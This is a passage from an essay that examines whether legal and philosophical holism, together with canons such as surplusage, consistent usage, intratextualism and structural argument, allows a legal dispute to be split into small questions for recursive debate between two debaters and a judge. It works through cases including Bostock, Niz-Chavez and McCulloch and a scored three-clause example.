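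Joseph Raz, one of Dworkin's main critics, objected that law can guide people only if they can find out what it requires without reopening the moral reasons behind it. A park keeper must be able to learn the rule about bicycles without working out the best justification of English law. On Raz's view, a clause can have content that people identify from its words and its source, and the judge's task in a debate is much smaller than on Dworkin's.

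Even Dworkin didn't expect ordinary judges to work like Hercules. He said a judge should look first at the area of law in front of her and look beyond it only if several readings survive. In later essays he described lawyers as reasoning from the inside out, starting with a narrow question and moving to more general principles only when somebody gives them a reason to, though they can't rule out in advance that somebody will. Bob has a similar role in a debate, because he raises the challenges. But a challenge in recursive debate leads to a smaller question, while Dworkin's lawyers respond to one by moving to a larger question. If Bob objects that the reading of clause 2 conflicts with a general principle of liberty, further splitting may never produce a question small enough for the debate's judge to decide.

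### From "meaning depends on the whole" to "no part can be checked"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes the strongest form of meaning holism, on which changing the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the others. The usual argument starts from the inferences people draw with a word. For example, part of knowing what "squirrel" means is knowing that squirrels are animals. If some inferences belong to a word's meaning, and there is no principled way to separate them from the rest, then all of them belong to it. These inferences connect "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala", "Australia", and eventually every word in the language. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, doubts that Quine or Davidson held the extreme views that critics attribute to them, which is a reason to keep this argument separate from theirs.

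Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made the best-known objections. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, sets out the one they considered decisive:

1. Meanings are compositional.
2. The inferences people draw with words are not. Somebody may think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that brown things are, or that cows are.
3. So the meaning of a word can't be the set of inferences people draw with it.

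Holists can reply that "if it's a cow, it's dangerous" is one of the inferences this person draws from "brown". But then the meaning of "brown" depends partly on what she believes about brown cows, so the meaning of the complex phrase helps determine the meanings of the simple words, as well as the other way around.

Fodor and Lepore's other main objection was that holism makes meaning too unstable. If all of a person's beliefs contribute to what she means, two people with different beliefs mean different things by every word. Alice, who thinks bicycles are vehicles, and Bob, who thinks they aren't, would not be disagreeing, because they would be using "vehicle" in different senses. A lawyer who objects to recursive debate therefore can't rely on a holism this strong, because it would also imply that opposing sides in a lawsuit don't really disagree about what counts as a vehicle.

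Some holists avoid this result by bringing in context. Akeel Bilgrami argued that only a few beliefs matter on any one occasion. When somebody offers sugar with coffee, both people need to know that sugar is sweet, but their other beliefs about sugar make no difference. A debater who quotes the relevant definition to the judge relies on a similar idea. A difficulty arises when the disputed belief is itself the relevant one. Bilgrami left such beliefs out of the shared meaning. Alice and Bob then share a sense of "vehicle" that includes cars and lorries and leaves bicycles open. They can disagree about bicycles, but the judge can't use that shared sense to decide who is right.

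Jackman's solution separates what a word means from why it means that. Finding out why "cow" applies to cows may require considering everything a speaker believes, because an interpretation of one word affects the best interpretation of others. What the word means can still be stated briefly: "cow" applies to cows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that many different patterns of use could give a word the same meaning. If the council adds a clause about the café's opening hours, the by-law as a whole changes, but "vehicle" still means what it did.

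The inference from "meaning depends on the whole" to "no part can be checked" therefore needs two further premises. The first is that differences elsewhere in the law usually change the clause's meaning, but most don't. The second is that the judge can't take account of the differences that matter without deciding other disputed points. That is true where there is mutual dependence, and may be true of Dworkin's kind of weighing, but it doesn't follow from holism in general. Holism is a good reason to let Bob quote from anywhere, since nobody can tell beforehand which distant passage will matter.

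People's ability to understand single sentences is strong evidence that the parts of a text have meanings that can be grasped one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about the sentences that lawyers argue over. The encyclopedia entry on compositionality acknowledges that a general ability to understand new sentences can't rule out isolated exceptions. Disputed clauses are also far from a random sample of English. People don't litigate clear questions, such as whether a lorry is a vehicle, so the clauses that reach a judge are mostly ones on which ordinary understanding has already failed to produce agreement.

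### "A notice to appear"

Judges have a smaller version of this dispute. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia argue in *Textualism's Defining Moment* (2023) that the US Supreme Court's textualists are divided between compositional and holistic reading. In compositional reading, a judge defines each word separately and then combines the definitions, while in holistic reading, the judge asks how an ordinary reader would understand the clause as a whole.

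The first example is *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Under a 1996 immigration law, some people in the United States without permission can ask to stay if they have been there continuously for ten years. The clock stops when the government serves "a notice to appear" for a deportation hearing. The notice must include the time and place of the hearing, among other details. Agusto Niz-Chavez received a notice that lacked some of the required details before his ten years were up, and then a second document with the rest. The question was whether the two documents together had stopped the clock.

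Justice Neil Gorsuch, for the majority, held that the government had to put all the required information in a single notice, because "a" normally means one. The government had argued that the statute defines a notice to appear as "written notice", which could arrive in several parts. Gorsuch answered that "a" stands outside the defined term, so the law still requires "a" written notice after the definition is substituted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, saw only three conditions: the notice had to be written, the immigrant had to receive it, and it had to contain the required information. He argued that people can submit "a job application" in instalments, and that the government can do the same with a notice to appear.

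Gorsuch offered his own comparison: someone who buys "a car" would hardly expect to receive the chassis today and the wheels next week. Both comparisons are sound, which suggests that the effect of "a" depends on the noun after it. If Alice offered the leaf question "Does 'a' mean one?", the judge would say yes, and Alice would learn little about the case. A better leaf question would be whether an ordinary reader would call two incomplete letters, taken together, a notice to appear. That question covers the whole phrase, but the judge can answer it without reading the rest of immigration law. The dispute can therefore still be split when the statute is read holistically in Kavanaugh's sense, though the smallest useful leaf becomes a few words longer.

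### "Because of sex"

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is harder for recursive debate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" that individual's sex. The Court had to decide whether an employer breaks this rule by firing somebody for being gay or transgender. Gorsuch again wrote for the majority, and again he started with the separate words:

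- "Sex" refers to whether somebody is male or female, as the majority assumed for the sake of argument.
- "Because of" means that the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different.
- To "discriminate against" somebody is to treat that person worse than others in a similar position.
- The law protects each "individual", so it is no defence that an employer treats men and women equally badly as groups.

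He then combined them. Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. If the man had been a woman, he would still have his job, so the employer has discriminated against him because of his sex.

Kavanaugh accepted that discrimination because of sex might literally include discrimination because of sexual orientation, but said the Court should follow the ordinary meaning of the whole phrase. He pointed out that a "cold war" isn't any war in winter. He also used the example of a ban on vehicles in the park, which might literally cover a baby's pushchair, though no good judge would read it that way. He argued that in ordinary speech people treat the two kinds of discrimination as different things.

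In a debate, Kavanaugh could accept all of Gorsuch's definitions and still reject the conclusion. Eskridge and colleagues note that all the textualists who wrote opinions took "because of" to involve this kind of causation. They disagreed about whether the meanings of the words settle the meaning of the phrase, which is a dispute about the rule for combining them. Adopting Gorsuch's rule at the outset would therefore decide the debate against Kavanaugh, while treating the whole phrase as a single unit would rule out Gorsuch's argument.

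Alice could instead offer a subclaim about method, such as that courts follow the meanings of the individual words when these conflict with the meaning of the whole phrase. The judge would have little to check it against. Eskridge and colleagues report that each Justice moves between compositional and holistic reading from case to case. Justice Clarence Thomas strongly favours compositional reading in his own opinions, yet he joined Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Bostock*. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), Thomas and Gorsuch both set compositional reading aside. The workplace safety agency had power to issue emergency rules against "agents determined to be toxic or physically harmful", but they joined an opinion that refused to let it impose a vaccination rule on large employers to protect workers from COVID-19. Eskridge and colleagues also find that the choice between compositional and holistic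 reading is only one of twelve that textualists make without a settled answer.

A debate about *Bostock* could still usefully establish that the employer loses if the meanings of the individual words control and may win if the meaning of the whole phrase controls. The judge would then know that she still had to decide which of the two controls.

### Gienapp's argument against originalism

In his *Bostock* dissent, Alito asked how people in 1964 would have applied the new law to the facts of the case, and concluded that the majority's reading would have shocked them. Eskridge and colleagues object that the question is anachronistic, because Americans in 1964 didn't recognise gay men and lesbians as a social group in the way people do now. They prefer to ask what concept the statute contained, and then to apply that concept to the present.

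Jonathan Gienapp, a historian of the American founding, thinks that even the concepts are hard to recover piece by piece. His *Historicism and Holism* (2015) applied holism to originalism, the view that judges should follow the original meaning of the US Constitution. In an essay excerpted by the history website Bunk, he calls the originalists' method "atomistic translation", meaning that they take a word or phrase from the eighteenth century and look for a modern equivalent. He objects that the word belonged to a way of thinking very unlike the modern one, so a historian has to understand that way of thinking before translating any part of it.

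An English park rule from the 1790s might keep out "idle and disorderly persons". Looking up each word would suggest lazy people who behave badly. But English vagrancy law used the phrase for a legal category that included people who refused to work for the usual wages. A reader would miss this without knowing something about how parishes dealt with the poor.

Bob can repair that mistake by quoting the vagrancy statute. Gienapp's argument is a bigger problem for recursive debate if the necessary background is a skill that historians acquire over years, rather than a set of facts anyone could quote. His later post for the history blog Process is titled *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, after this distinction. Alice can't turn a skill into a list of subclaims, and a judge without the skill may answer a leaf question wrongly even with the right documents in front of her. According to a review,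 also on Bunk, his later book *Against Constitutional Originalism* goes further and argues that Americans of the founding era didn't think of the Constitution as having a fixed meaning. If so, a leaf question about what a clause originally meant may rest on an assumption that the people who adopted the clause would have rejected.

Randy Barnett, a leading originalist, accepted Gienapp's description of originalism but, as Gienapp reports, rejected most of what he said about historical method. Another originalist reply, Law & Liberty's *Originalism Historically Conceived*, attacks Gienapp's historicism as relativism, the view that historical knowledge depends on the historian's standpoint. That charge seems too strong, since someone who says a text is hard to translate is still claiming that some translations are better than others.

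The legal scholar Lawrence Solum gives a more useful answer. He holds that the original meaning of a clause includes what its context added to the ordinary sense of its words. On this view, originalists don't have to translate word by word and can use the same historical evidence as Gienapp. The two sides then disagree about how much background a reader needs, which varies from clause to clause. The Constitution requires a President to be at least thirty-five, and a judge can check what that meant in 1788 with almost no history. She would need much more to check what "the freedom of speech" meant in 1791.

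## What the whole-text and structural canons ask a judge to check

Lawyers have their own rules for reading a text as a whole, and these are more definite than philosophers' holism. Most of the canons, written out as claims, are about each clause in turn, though they sound as if a judge has to take in an entire statute at once. Bob can defeat such a claim by naming a single clause for which it is false.

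### The canons as claims about every clause

Suppose that Alice proposes a reading, R, of a disputed clause. Three canons then commit her to further claims:

- Whole-text canon: for every other provision in the text, R does not conflict with it.
- Surplusage canon: for every provision in the text, there is some situation in which it makes a difference, even if R is correct.
- Consistent-usage presumption: for every other place where the disputed word appears, the meaning that R gives it fits there too.

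Each of these is a conjunction of many claims, and a single false one makes the whole false. But Bob can read the by-law and quote the clause most damaging to Alice's argument, and the judge then compares two passages.

*Holistic Constitutional Interpretation* (Smith, 2026) gives a simple example from the Florida constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishment". If a defendant argued that this rules out the death penalty, Bob would only have to quote the next sentence, which makes the death penalty "an authorized punishment for capital crimes". A judge can check a claim about consistent usage in the same way. If Alice claims that "vehicle" includes bicycles throughout the by-law, Bob might cite clause 12, "Vehicles must display a number plate", and the judge decides whether her meaning fits that sentence.

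The surplusage canon takes a little longer, because Alice gets a chance to reply:

1. Alice reads "No vehicles in the park" as a ban on bicycles and claims that every other clause still has some effect.
2. Bob names clause 17, "Bicycles must show a lamp after dusk." He argues that if bicycles can't enter the park, this clause never applies.
3. Alice has to produce one situation in which it does apply. She describes a cyclist on the lane outside the railings and claims that clause 1 puts the lane under the by-law as well.
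4. Bob disputes this, and the judge reads clause 1 to see whether it covers the lane.

Alice made a claim about every clause, Bob chose one of them, and Alice chose the situation. Irving and colleagues' proof that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE relies on this kind of alternation between "for every" and "there is some", so the surplusage canon suits recursive debate very well, at least in form.

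The US Supreme Court had a similar exchange in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). The Endangered Species Act forbids "taking" protected animals and defines "take" with a list of verbs that includes "harm", "wound", "kill" and "trap". The government wanted to stop landowners from destroying the animals' habitat. Justice John Paul Stevens, for the majority, argued that "harm" would add nothing to the other verbs unless it covered such indirect injury. Scalia, dissenting, gave examples where a narrower meaning would still add something, such as spraying an animal with mace. A judge doesn't need the rest of the Act to decide whether that harms an animal without wounding or trapping it.

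All this depends on Bob's search, of course, since a careless Bob may miss clause 17.

### Amar's intratextualism

In *Intratextualism*, Yale law professor Akhil Reed Amar (1999) expanded the consistent-usage presumption into a way of reading the US Constitution. He proposed that interpreters compare a disputed word with the same or a similar word in other clauses. One of his examples was Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel then investigating President Bill Clinton, whose appointment was constitutional only if he was an "inferior" officer. Amar looked for the meaning of "inferior" in the clauses on "inferior" courts and tribunals.

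An older example is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could set up a national bank. The Constitution lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for using its powers, and Maryland argued that this wording restricts Congress. Chief Justice John Marshall pointed to another clause, which forbids states to tax imports except where "absolutely necessary" for their inspection laws. Since the framers wrote "absolutely necessary" when they meant strict necessity, he reasoned, "necessary" alone should mean something weaker. A judge can check the difference in wording by reading the two clauses.

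Amar distinguishes three uses of the method, and they make quite different claims:

- As a dictionary, the Constitution can show that a word is capable of a certain meaning. One other clause is enough to prove this.
- As a concordance, it can show a pattern of usage that favours one reading. Each matching clause strengthens the case, but none of them proves it.
- As a rulebook, it requires interpreters to read parallel commands in parallel, unless there is a sound constitutional reason not to.

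The dictionary claim is a good leaf question. Bob can attack the rulebook claim by naming a parallel clause that Alice reads differently, but she can reply that there is a sound reason for the difference, and nobody has listed in advance which reasons count as sound. The concordance claim is a kind of weighing.

A year later, Vermeule and Young (2000) made several objections in *Hercules, Herbert, and Amar*, including one about where the comparison starts. To read clause A in the light of clause B, a judge must already know what B means. If finding that out always takes a further clause, she will never finish. In a debate, this problem arises whenever Bob cites a clause and Alice disputes its meaning too. They then have to continue until they reach a clause that they both read the same way, or one that the judge can understand from its own words. If they arrive back at the clause they started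 with, the clauses are mutually dependent.

Smith describes two Oklahoma decisions that show how such an argument can develop. In 1912, objectors claimed that the state couldn't issue bonds to pay off debts above the limit in its balanced-budget provision. The Oklahoma Supreme Court accepted that the provision, read alone, could mean this. It rejected that reading because it would put the constitution's provisions for the other functions of government below this one. When the dispute returned in 1913, a dissenting judge pointed to two more clauses, one allowing extra debts up to $400,000 and one allowing unlimited debt in wartime. He concluded that the state could cover casual deficits up to $400,000 with bonds but needed further approval for anything more. Both sides had read the provision in context, and each new clause raised a new question about how the clauses fitted together, though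 these questions were narrower than the one the court started with.

Vermeule and Young also argue that intratextualism is too flexible. In *McCulloch*, Marshall compared "necessary" with a clause that lets Congress make "needful" rules for the territories. That power clearly included creating territorial governments, so he inferred that Congress could also create a bank. But he had already relied on the difference in wording between "absolutely necessary" and "necessary" to treat them as different, and he now treated "needful" and "necessary" as alike. Vermeule and Young ask whether the difference between those two words should have mattered too. Alice could use whichever inference helped her, and the judge couldn't tell from the presumption alone which one was right.

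Their simplest counterexample to a strict rule of consistent usage is the word "Congress". The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts apply it to the whole federal government, although elsewhere in the Constitution "Congress" doesn't include the courts or the President.

Another objection is that people with different aims wrote different parts of the Constitution at different times. Amar argued that "speech" in the First Amendment chiefly means political speech, partly because the word clearly has that sense in the clause protecting "speech or debate" in Congress. He also read the First Amendment in light of the doctrine that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. Vermeule and Young reply that the Bill of Rights exists because the Antifederalists, who had opposed the Constitution, didn't trust that doctrine to protect people's rights. This is a good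 reason to doubt that the two clauses share a plan, but it concerns a particular pair of clauses, so Bob can raise it whenever Alice relies on such a pair. The judge can then consider who wrote each clause and why, without deciding whether the Constitution as a whole is coherent.

Finally, Vermeule and Young suspect that real judges would make more mistakes by looking for patterns across the Constitution than by studying one clause at a time. Real judges are less like Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, than like his ordinary judge, Herbert, who has limited time and knowledge. Recursive debate could help Herbert considerably, because Alice and Bob do the searching and he only compares the passages they find. It would help him less in deciding how much a similarity between two clauses should count.

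### Presumptions and exceptions

The canons have exceptions, which makes them harder to debate. The Congressional Research Service describes the canons about language as aids, not "rules of law", and says any of them may give way if the context suggests a different meaning. So when Bob shows that Alice's reading makes clause 17 redundant, he has given a reason against it but hasn't refuted it. The council may have repeated itself to be sure, or forgotten to delete an old clause. The judge can check whether the clause is redundant separately from deciding how much the redundancy matters.

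Even a plain contradiction may not defeat a reading. Smith describes a 1969 Arizona case that arose after voters had approved two conflicting constitutional amendments. One abolished the office of State Auditor and gave the remaining executive officers two-year terms. The other gave executive officers four-year terms and included the State Auditor among them. Anyone could quickly find the conflict by comparing the two passages, but to resolve it the Arizona Supreme Court had to ask what each amendment was meant to achieve. It kept the abolition from the first and the four-year terms from the second.

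Some courts have definite rules for conflicts between provisions. In New Mexico, a specific provision prevails over a general one, whichever came first. An Oklahoma court held that a later provision must prevail over an earlier one on the same subject. Either rule could serve as a combining rule in a debate. But they give opposite results when an old, specific clause conflicts with a new, general one, so the debaters would have to agree beforehand which to apply. That should be easy enough in a state whose courts have settled which rule takes priority.

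Most canons have no such order. *The New Textualism and Normative Canons* (Eskridge 2013) reviews a book by Scalia and Bryan Garner that set out 57 "valid canons" to make judges' decisions more predictable. Eskridge replied that any difficult case involves as many as twelve to fifteen of them, which support different readings. He and his co-authors had also found 187 canons in the Supreme Court's opinions under its two most recent Chief Justices. More than a dozen of Scalia and Garner's canons were relevant in *Sweet Home*, where Stevens and Scalia each assembled an impressive list. Eskridge had the impression that the canons were for display and that deeper principles had produced both opinions.

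If he is right, a debate about canons might check claims that had little to do with why the judges decided as they did. The Congressional Research Service is less pessimistic. It points out that a case can have more than one defensible answer even if the judges did not choose the outcome first, and that one canon may fit a particular case especially well. Even on Eskridge's account, the question of whether "harm" would be redundant has an answer that the judge can look for, but she has no rule for combining that answer with a dozen others.

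### Three clauses that depend on each other

Mutual dependence is harder to handle than a single conflicting clause, but an invented example shows how far such a dispute can still be split.

Suppose that the word "vehicle" appears in three clauses of the by-law. In each, it could have a broad meaning that includes bicycles or a narrow one that covers only motor vehicles. Alice and Bob agree to measure the support for each reading in points:

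- Clause A is "No vehicles on the footpaths." Bicycles endanger walkers, so A taken alone favours the broad meaning by 4.
- Clause B is "Vehicles must display a parking permit." Taken alone, it favours the narrow meaning by 3.
- Clause C is "The keeper may tow away vehicles left overnight." It also favours the narrow meaning by 3.

They also agree that consistent usage counts for something. Giving "vehicle" the same meaning in A and B adds 4 points, and giving it the same meaning in A and C adds another 4. (A similar bonus for B and C would make no difference to the three most important combinations, since B and C match in all of them.) There are eight possible combinations:

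| A | B | C | Points from the clauses alone | Points for matching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Broad | Broad | Broad | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Broad | Broad | Narrow | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Broad | Narrow | Broad | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Broad | Narrow | Narrow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Narrow | Broad | Narrow | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Narrow | Narrow | Broad | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Narrow | Broad | Broad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

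A judge who takes the clauses one at a time will read A broadly and the other two narrowly, for a total of 10. Four other combinations have higher totals, and the highest is 14, from reading all three narrowly. The lawyer who insists on reading the text as a whole is therefore right about clause A, because the narrow meaning is correct even though the clause's own words fit the broad one better.

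Yet the comparison depends on only five numbers, one for each clause and one for each of the two matches. Although the right readings of the clauses depend on each other, the judge can consider each number separately. She can ask how strongly A favours the broad meaning when taken alone, or how likely it is that the council used "vehicle" in the same sense in A and B, before deciding how to read any of the clauses.

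In a debate, Alice would state the five numbers and claim that the narrow reading of all three clauses is best. Bob could dispute a number or name a combination he thinks scores higher. If he names the broad reading of all three, the points for matching cancel out because both combinations are consistent, and the judge compares the 3 + 3 for B and C with the 4 for A. If he names the result of reading each clause alone, the points for B and C cancel out, and she compares the 4 + 4 for matching with the 4 for A.

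However, a small change in one number can change the answer. If A favours the broad meaning by 6 instead of 4, the broad reading of all three clauses also scores 14 and ties. If A favours it by 7, the broad reading scores highest. Two judges could therefore agree on four of the five numbers and still read every clause differently.

The method would work in principle for a longer text. Forty clauses with two readings each have about a trillion combinations, but the method needs at most 820 numbers, one for each clause (40) and one for each pair of clauses (780). Finding the best combination might be very difficult. But once Alice has proposed one and Bob has named a rival, they need to argue only about the numbers that affect the difference between the two.

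All this assumes that the numbers are fixed, agreed and additive. Fixed means that A favours the broad meaning by 4 however the judge reads B and C. Additive means that she can add the points up. Adding them would be wrong if, say, the council had copied the wording of clause C from clause B, because 3 + 3 would then count much of the same evidence twice. The debaters could correct for that with another number for the pair. But some effects might appear only when three clauses are taken together, and forty clauses contain 9,880 groups of three. In the most extreme case, each of the trillion combinations would need its own number, which nobody could work out from the parts. A lawyer who thinks that a statute can't be split at all has to believe something like this. It seems unlikely for most statutes, since lawyers argue about them by pointing to particular clauses.

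Agreement on the numbers is the most doubtful of the three assumptions, since judges don't score clauses. A judge might be confident that A favours the broad meaning but have no idea whether it does so by 4 or by 6, and here that determines whether the result is a clear answer or a tie.

### Patterns that no single clause contains

Smith defends a broader method he calls holistic interpretation. An intratextualist compares clauses that share a word, but Smith would let an interpreter use any provision that bears on the disputed one. He treats rules against conflict and redundancy as limited versions of this method, because they use the rest of a text only to rule readings out. The full method also uses other provisions to judge a reading more or less plausible.

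Smith gives the example of a state constitution that protects life, liberty and property, and separately limits marriage to one man and one woman. The question is whether the general guarantee protects people from discrimination over their sexual orientation. The marriage clause doesn't contradict the answer "yes", but an interpreter might take it as evidence for "no", since the same document restricts the rights of same-sex couples. If Bob quotes the marriage clause, the judge can compare the two passages, as she did with the Florida constitution, but this time the comparison only makes "yes" somewhat less likely.

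Several provisions can also combine to support a reading. In 2022 the North Carolina Supreme Court held that life imprisonment without parole was cruel for a juvenile who could be reformed. It relied on the state constitution's ban on cruel or unusual punishments, its provision that punishment should reform offenders as well as satisfy justice, and its guarantees of education. Bob would be right to point out that the education guarantees are not about prison sentences, but the court used them to support its reading of the punishment clause.

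*Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) contains the most famous argument of this kind. Justice William O. Douglas combined several amendments to find a right to privacy that protected the use of contraceptives. The Third Amendment keeps soldiers out of private houses in peacetime, the Fourth protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Fifth protects them from having to incriminate themselves. If the leaf question is whether a particular amendment creates a general right to privacy, the judge will probably answer no each time, and Douglas's argument will fail. If the question is whether the amendment protects some part of private life from the government, she may well answer yes each time. The second question is closer to Douglas's argument, but nobody can say how many such amendments add up to a general right.

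Smith reports that Steven Calabresi and Justin Braga criticised Douglas because most of the rights he listed served values other than privacy. They accept holistic interpretation where it "makes sense", but Smith complains that they give no test for when it does. He also describes Michael Coenen's proposal to combine rights mathematically, in which each right contributes "unconstitutionality points" and a law is invalid if the total is high enough. This would be a proper combining rule, with the low sensitivity that debate theorists want if the total was well above the threshold. The difficulty, as in the three-clause example, is that somebody has to set the points.

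Smith acknowledges that courts may struggle to decide which other provisions are relevant, how many to consider and how much each should count. He answers that arguments from other provisions at least stay within the document. He also cites Adam Samaha's finding that giving judges more sources needn't give them more freedom if strict rules forbid picking only the convenient ones. Recursive debate has a similar safeguard for the choice of provisions, because Bob can quote any that Alice left out.

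A stronger kind of holism, which Solum calls organic unity holism, would rule out recursive debate altogether. It holds that only the Constitution as a whole has meaning, while single clauses have none. Solum rejects it, and Smith agrees, because a clause can be the subject of a dispute while the rest of the document serves as evidence about it. Sometimes the judge needs only the rest of the sentence. For example, the Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence". A judge who reads the whole sentence will understand that this means riots and rebellions, because the sentence is about protecting states and mentions invasion just before the phrase. Many readers today would take the phrase alone to mean violence within a family.

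### Structural argument

Structural arguments depend less on wording than the other arguments discussed so far. Charles Black, who made the method famous in a 1969 book, described it as inference from the "structures and relationships" that a constitution creates. Courts use it to decide matters that no clause mentions.

The usual example is the second half of *McCulloch*, about whether Maryland could tax the national bank. Marshall admitted that the Constitution had no express provision on this. He relied on a principle so interwoven with the document that it was "incapable of being separated from it, without rending it into shreds". This sounds like a flat denial that the argument could be split. But the argument itself, as Amar sets it out, has fairly distinct steps:

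1. Congress may create the bank.
2. If Maryland may tax the bank a little, it may tax it a lot, because courts can't draw a principled line between acceptable and excessive taxes.
3. If it may tax the bank, it may tax or obstruct every other federal institution.
4. Maryland would then control a government that belongs to the whole country, most of whose people it doesn't represent.
5. Under the Constitution, a part cannot control the whole.

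Bob can dispute any of these. An experienced judge could give a useful answer to the second, for example, by considering how courts would try to draw the line. The fifth, the principle that Marshall thought inseparable from the document, is much harder to check. Bob might quote the clause that forbids states to tax imports and exports, and argue that by mentioning these taxes the Constitution leaves states free to impose others. Marshall took the same clause as proof that the Constitution can limit state taxes, and inferred a further limit that it doesn't mention. The judge can't determine which inference is right by reading the clause.

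Amar finds that Marshall argued for federal power from wording, history, practical consequences and earlier decisions, as well as from structure. Marshall's argument from wording was that the "necessary and proper" clause begins "Congress shall have power", as a grant of power would, while a restriction would more naturally begin "no laws shall be passed". His argument from history was that the framers had no reason to disguise a restriction as a grant, since their main opponents already feared that the new government would be too strong. His argument from consequences was that the government might have to move money across a vast country to pay its armies. Bob could test each of these arguments separately. For example, Marshall mentioned that courts had already treated the law creating the bank as valid, and Bob could reply that the defendants in those cases may never have challenged it.

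Modern courts still argue from structure. In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the Supreme Court held that states could not use the Fourteenth Amendment to keep Donald Trump off the presidential ballot. Smith notes that the Court paid little attention to the extensive historical research on the provision's original meaning. It reasoned instead that the amendment's function was to limit state power, and that letting states disqualify presidential candidates would not fit that function. A judge could check that the amendment limits the states in other respects, but it is less clear how she would check that this excludes the disputed power, since a law that mostly limits the states might also give them some power. John Manning has criticised the Court for "free-form" structural arguments that derive specific limits from very general ideas about federalism.

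Black thought structural reasoning had an advantage over close reading of the wording, because a structural argument has to make "current, practical sense". This requirement suggests some narrow questions to check, such as whether a national bank could operate if every state were free to tax it. But to answer them, the judge has to consider what the bank and the federal government are for.

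## Purposive reading and the view that interpretation is a single operation

Structural arguments depend on what an institution is for, and many courts likewise consider the purpose of every legal text they interpret. Several of these courts describe interpretation as a single operation, in which the judge considers text, context and purpose together instead of in stages. But judges who describe it this way usually still give their reasons one at a time, and appeal judges correct those reasons individually. This suggests that the reasons can be checked separately. If they couldn't be, recursive debate would be unsuitable for treaties, English contracts and much of European law.

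### Courts that treat interpretation as one operation

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules for reading treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". She also considers any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. Article 32 lets her use other material, such as drafting records, to confirm her reading, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result.

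The International Law Commission (2018), the United Nations body that drafted these rules, describes the process as "a single combined operation" in which no type of evidence always has priority. But its commentary divides the operation into two steps. The interpreter first identifies how each type of evidence bears on the case, then throws them "into the crucible" and decides how much weight each deserves. Recursive debate suits the first step, since Alice and Bob can argue about what a drafting record shows before anyone decides how much it counts. The Commission gives some guidance on the second step, such as that the weight of later practice depends on how clear and specific it is. This helps a judge compare two records of practice, but it doesn't help the judge weigh practice against purpose.

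English courts take a similar view of contracts. In *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* (2011), a bank had guaranteed refunds of buyers' advance payments to a shipyard, which then became insolvent. One paragraph of the guarantee listed events that entitled the buyers to a refund, and insolvency wasn't among them. The next paragraph promised to pay "all such sums", which could mean either the refunds due after those events or all the advance payments. Lord Clarke, for the UK Supreme Court, called interpretation "essentially one unitary exercise". He chose the reading that covered insolvency because it made better business sense, as buyers most need a refund guarantee when the yard can't pay. But he said that courts must apply unambiguous language, so business sense mattered only because the words had two possible meanings.

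In *Wood v Capita* (2017), Lord Hodge described the unitary exercise as a repeated process of checking. The court compares each suggested reading with the rest of the contract and examines its commercial consequences. It can start with the wording or the background, as long as it balances the two. Capita had bought an insurance broker, found that staff had misled customers, and wanted the seller to cover the cost of compensating the customers. The Supreme Court held that the clause Capita relied on covered only losses that followed a claim or complaint, whereas the broker had reported the problem itself. This result seemed less odd because the contract gave the buyer wider protection elsewhere, with a two-year time limit. A judge in a debate could check that time limit by reading one clause, but she would find it harder to say how much it should affect her reading of another clause.

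The European Court of Justice requires still more context. In *CILFIT* (1982), it held that a country's highest courts are excused from their duty to refer a question of European law to it if the answer is obvious. Before deciding that it is obvious, a judge must compare the different language versions, remember that European law may use terms in its own way, and read the provision in the light of European law as a whole, its objectives and its state of development. Debaters could divide the first two tasks between them because they are fairly definite, but not the third. Bob could still defeat a claim that the answer is obvious by citing one provision that raises a reasonable doubt.

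The German Constitutional Court went furthest in the *Southwest State* case (1951), about merging three states into what is now Baden-Württemberg. It held that nobody can interpret a constitutional provision in isolation, because the constitution forms an inner unity and its basic principles stand above the other provisions. Baden objected that voters in the other states could outvote its own. The Court read the principle of democracy together with that of federalism, and concluded that a state's right to decide its own future can give way to the interests of a larger whole. A judge could separately check whether the voting rules allowed the others to outvote Baden, but to decide how far one principle limits the other, she would have to weigh them much as Dworkin's ideal judge does. Even here, the Court ruled separately on the two statutes before it, striking down one that extended the terms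 of two state parliaments and upholding most of the one that organised the merger.

### Text first, purpose later

American textualists often follow a sequence instead. The judge starts with the text in its context and considers legislative history, or a purpose the text doesn't show, only if the meaning is still unclear. In *Connecticut National Bank v. Germain* (1992), Justice Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court that when a statute's words are unambiguous, "judicial inquiry is complete". Oregon's Supreme Court made this sequence a fixed procedure in 1993. Judges looked at text and context, then legislative history, then general maxims, and took each further step only if the meaning was still unclear. In 2009, after the legislature changed the law, the court let lawyers offer legislative history without first showing that the text was unclear.

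Considering the evidence in sequence gives recursive debate most of a combining rule. If the text clearly supports Alice or Bob, that debater wins. Otherwise they go on to the next kind of evidence. Nobody has to decide how much a committee report counts against a dictionary, because the debaters turn to the report only if the text is unclear.

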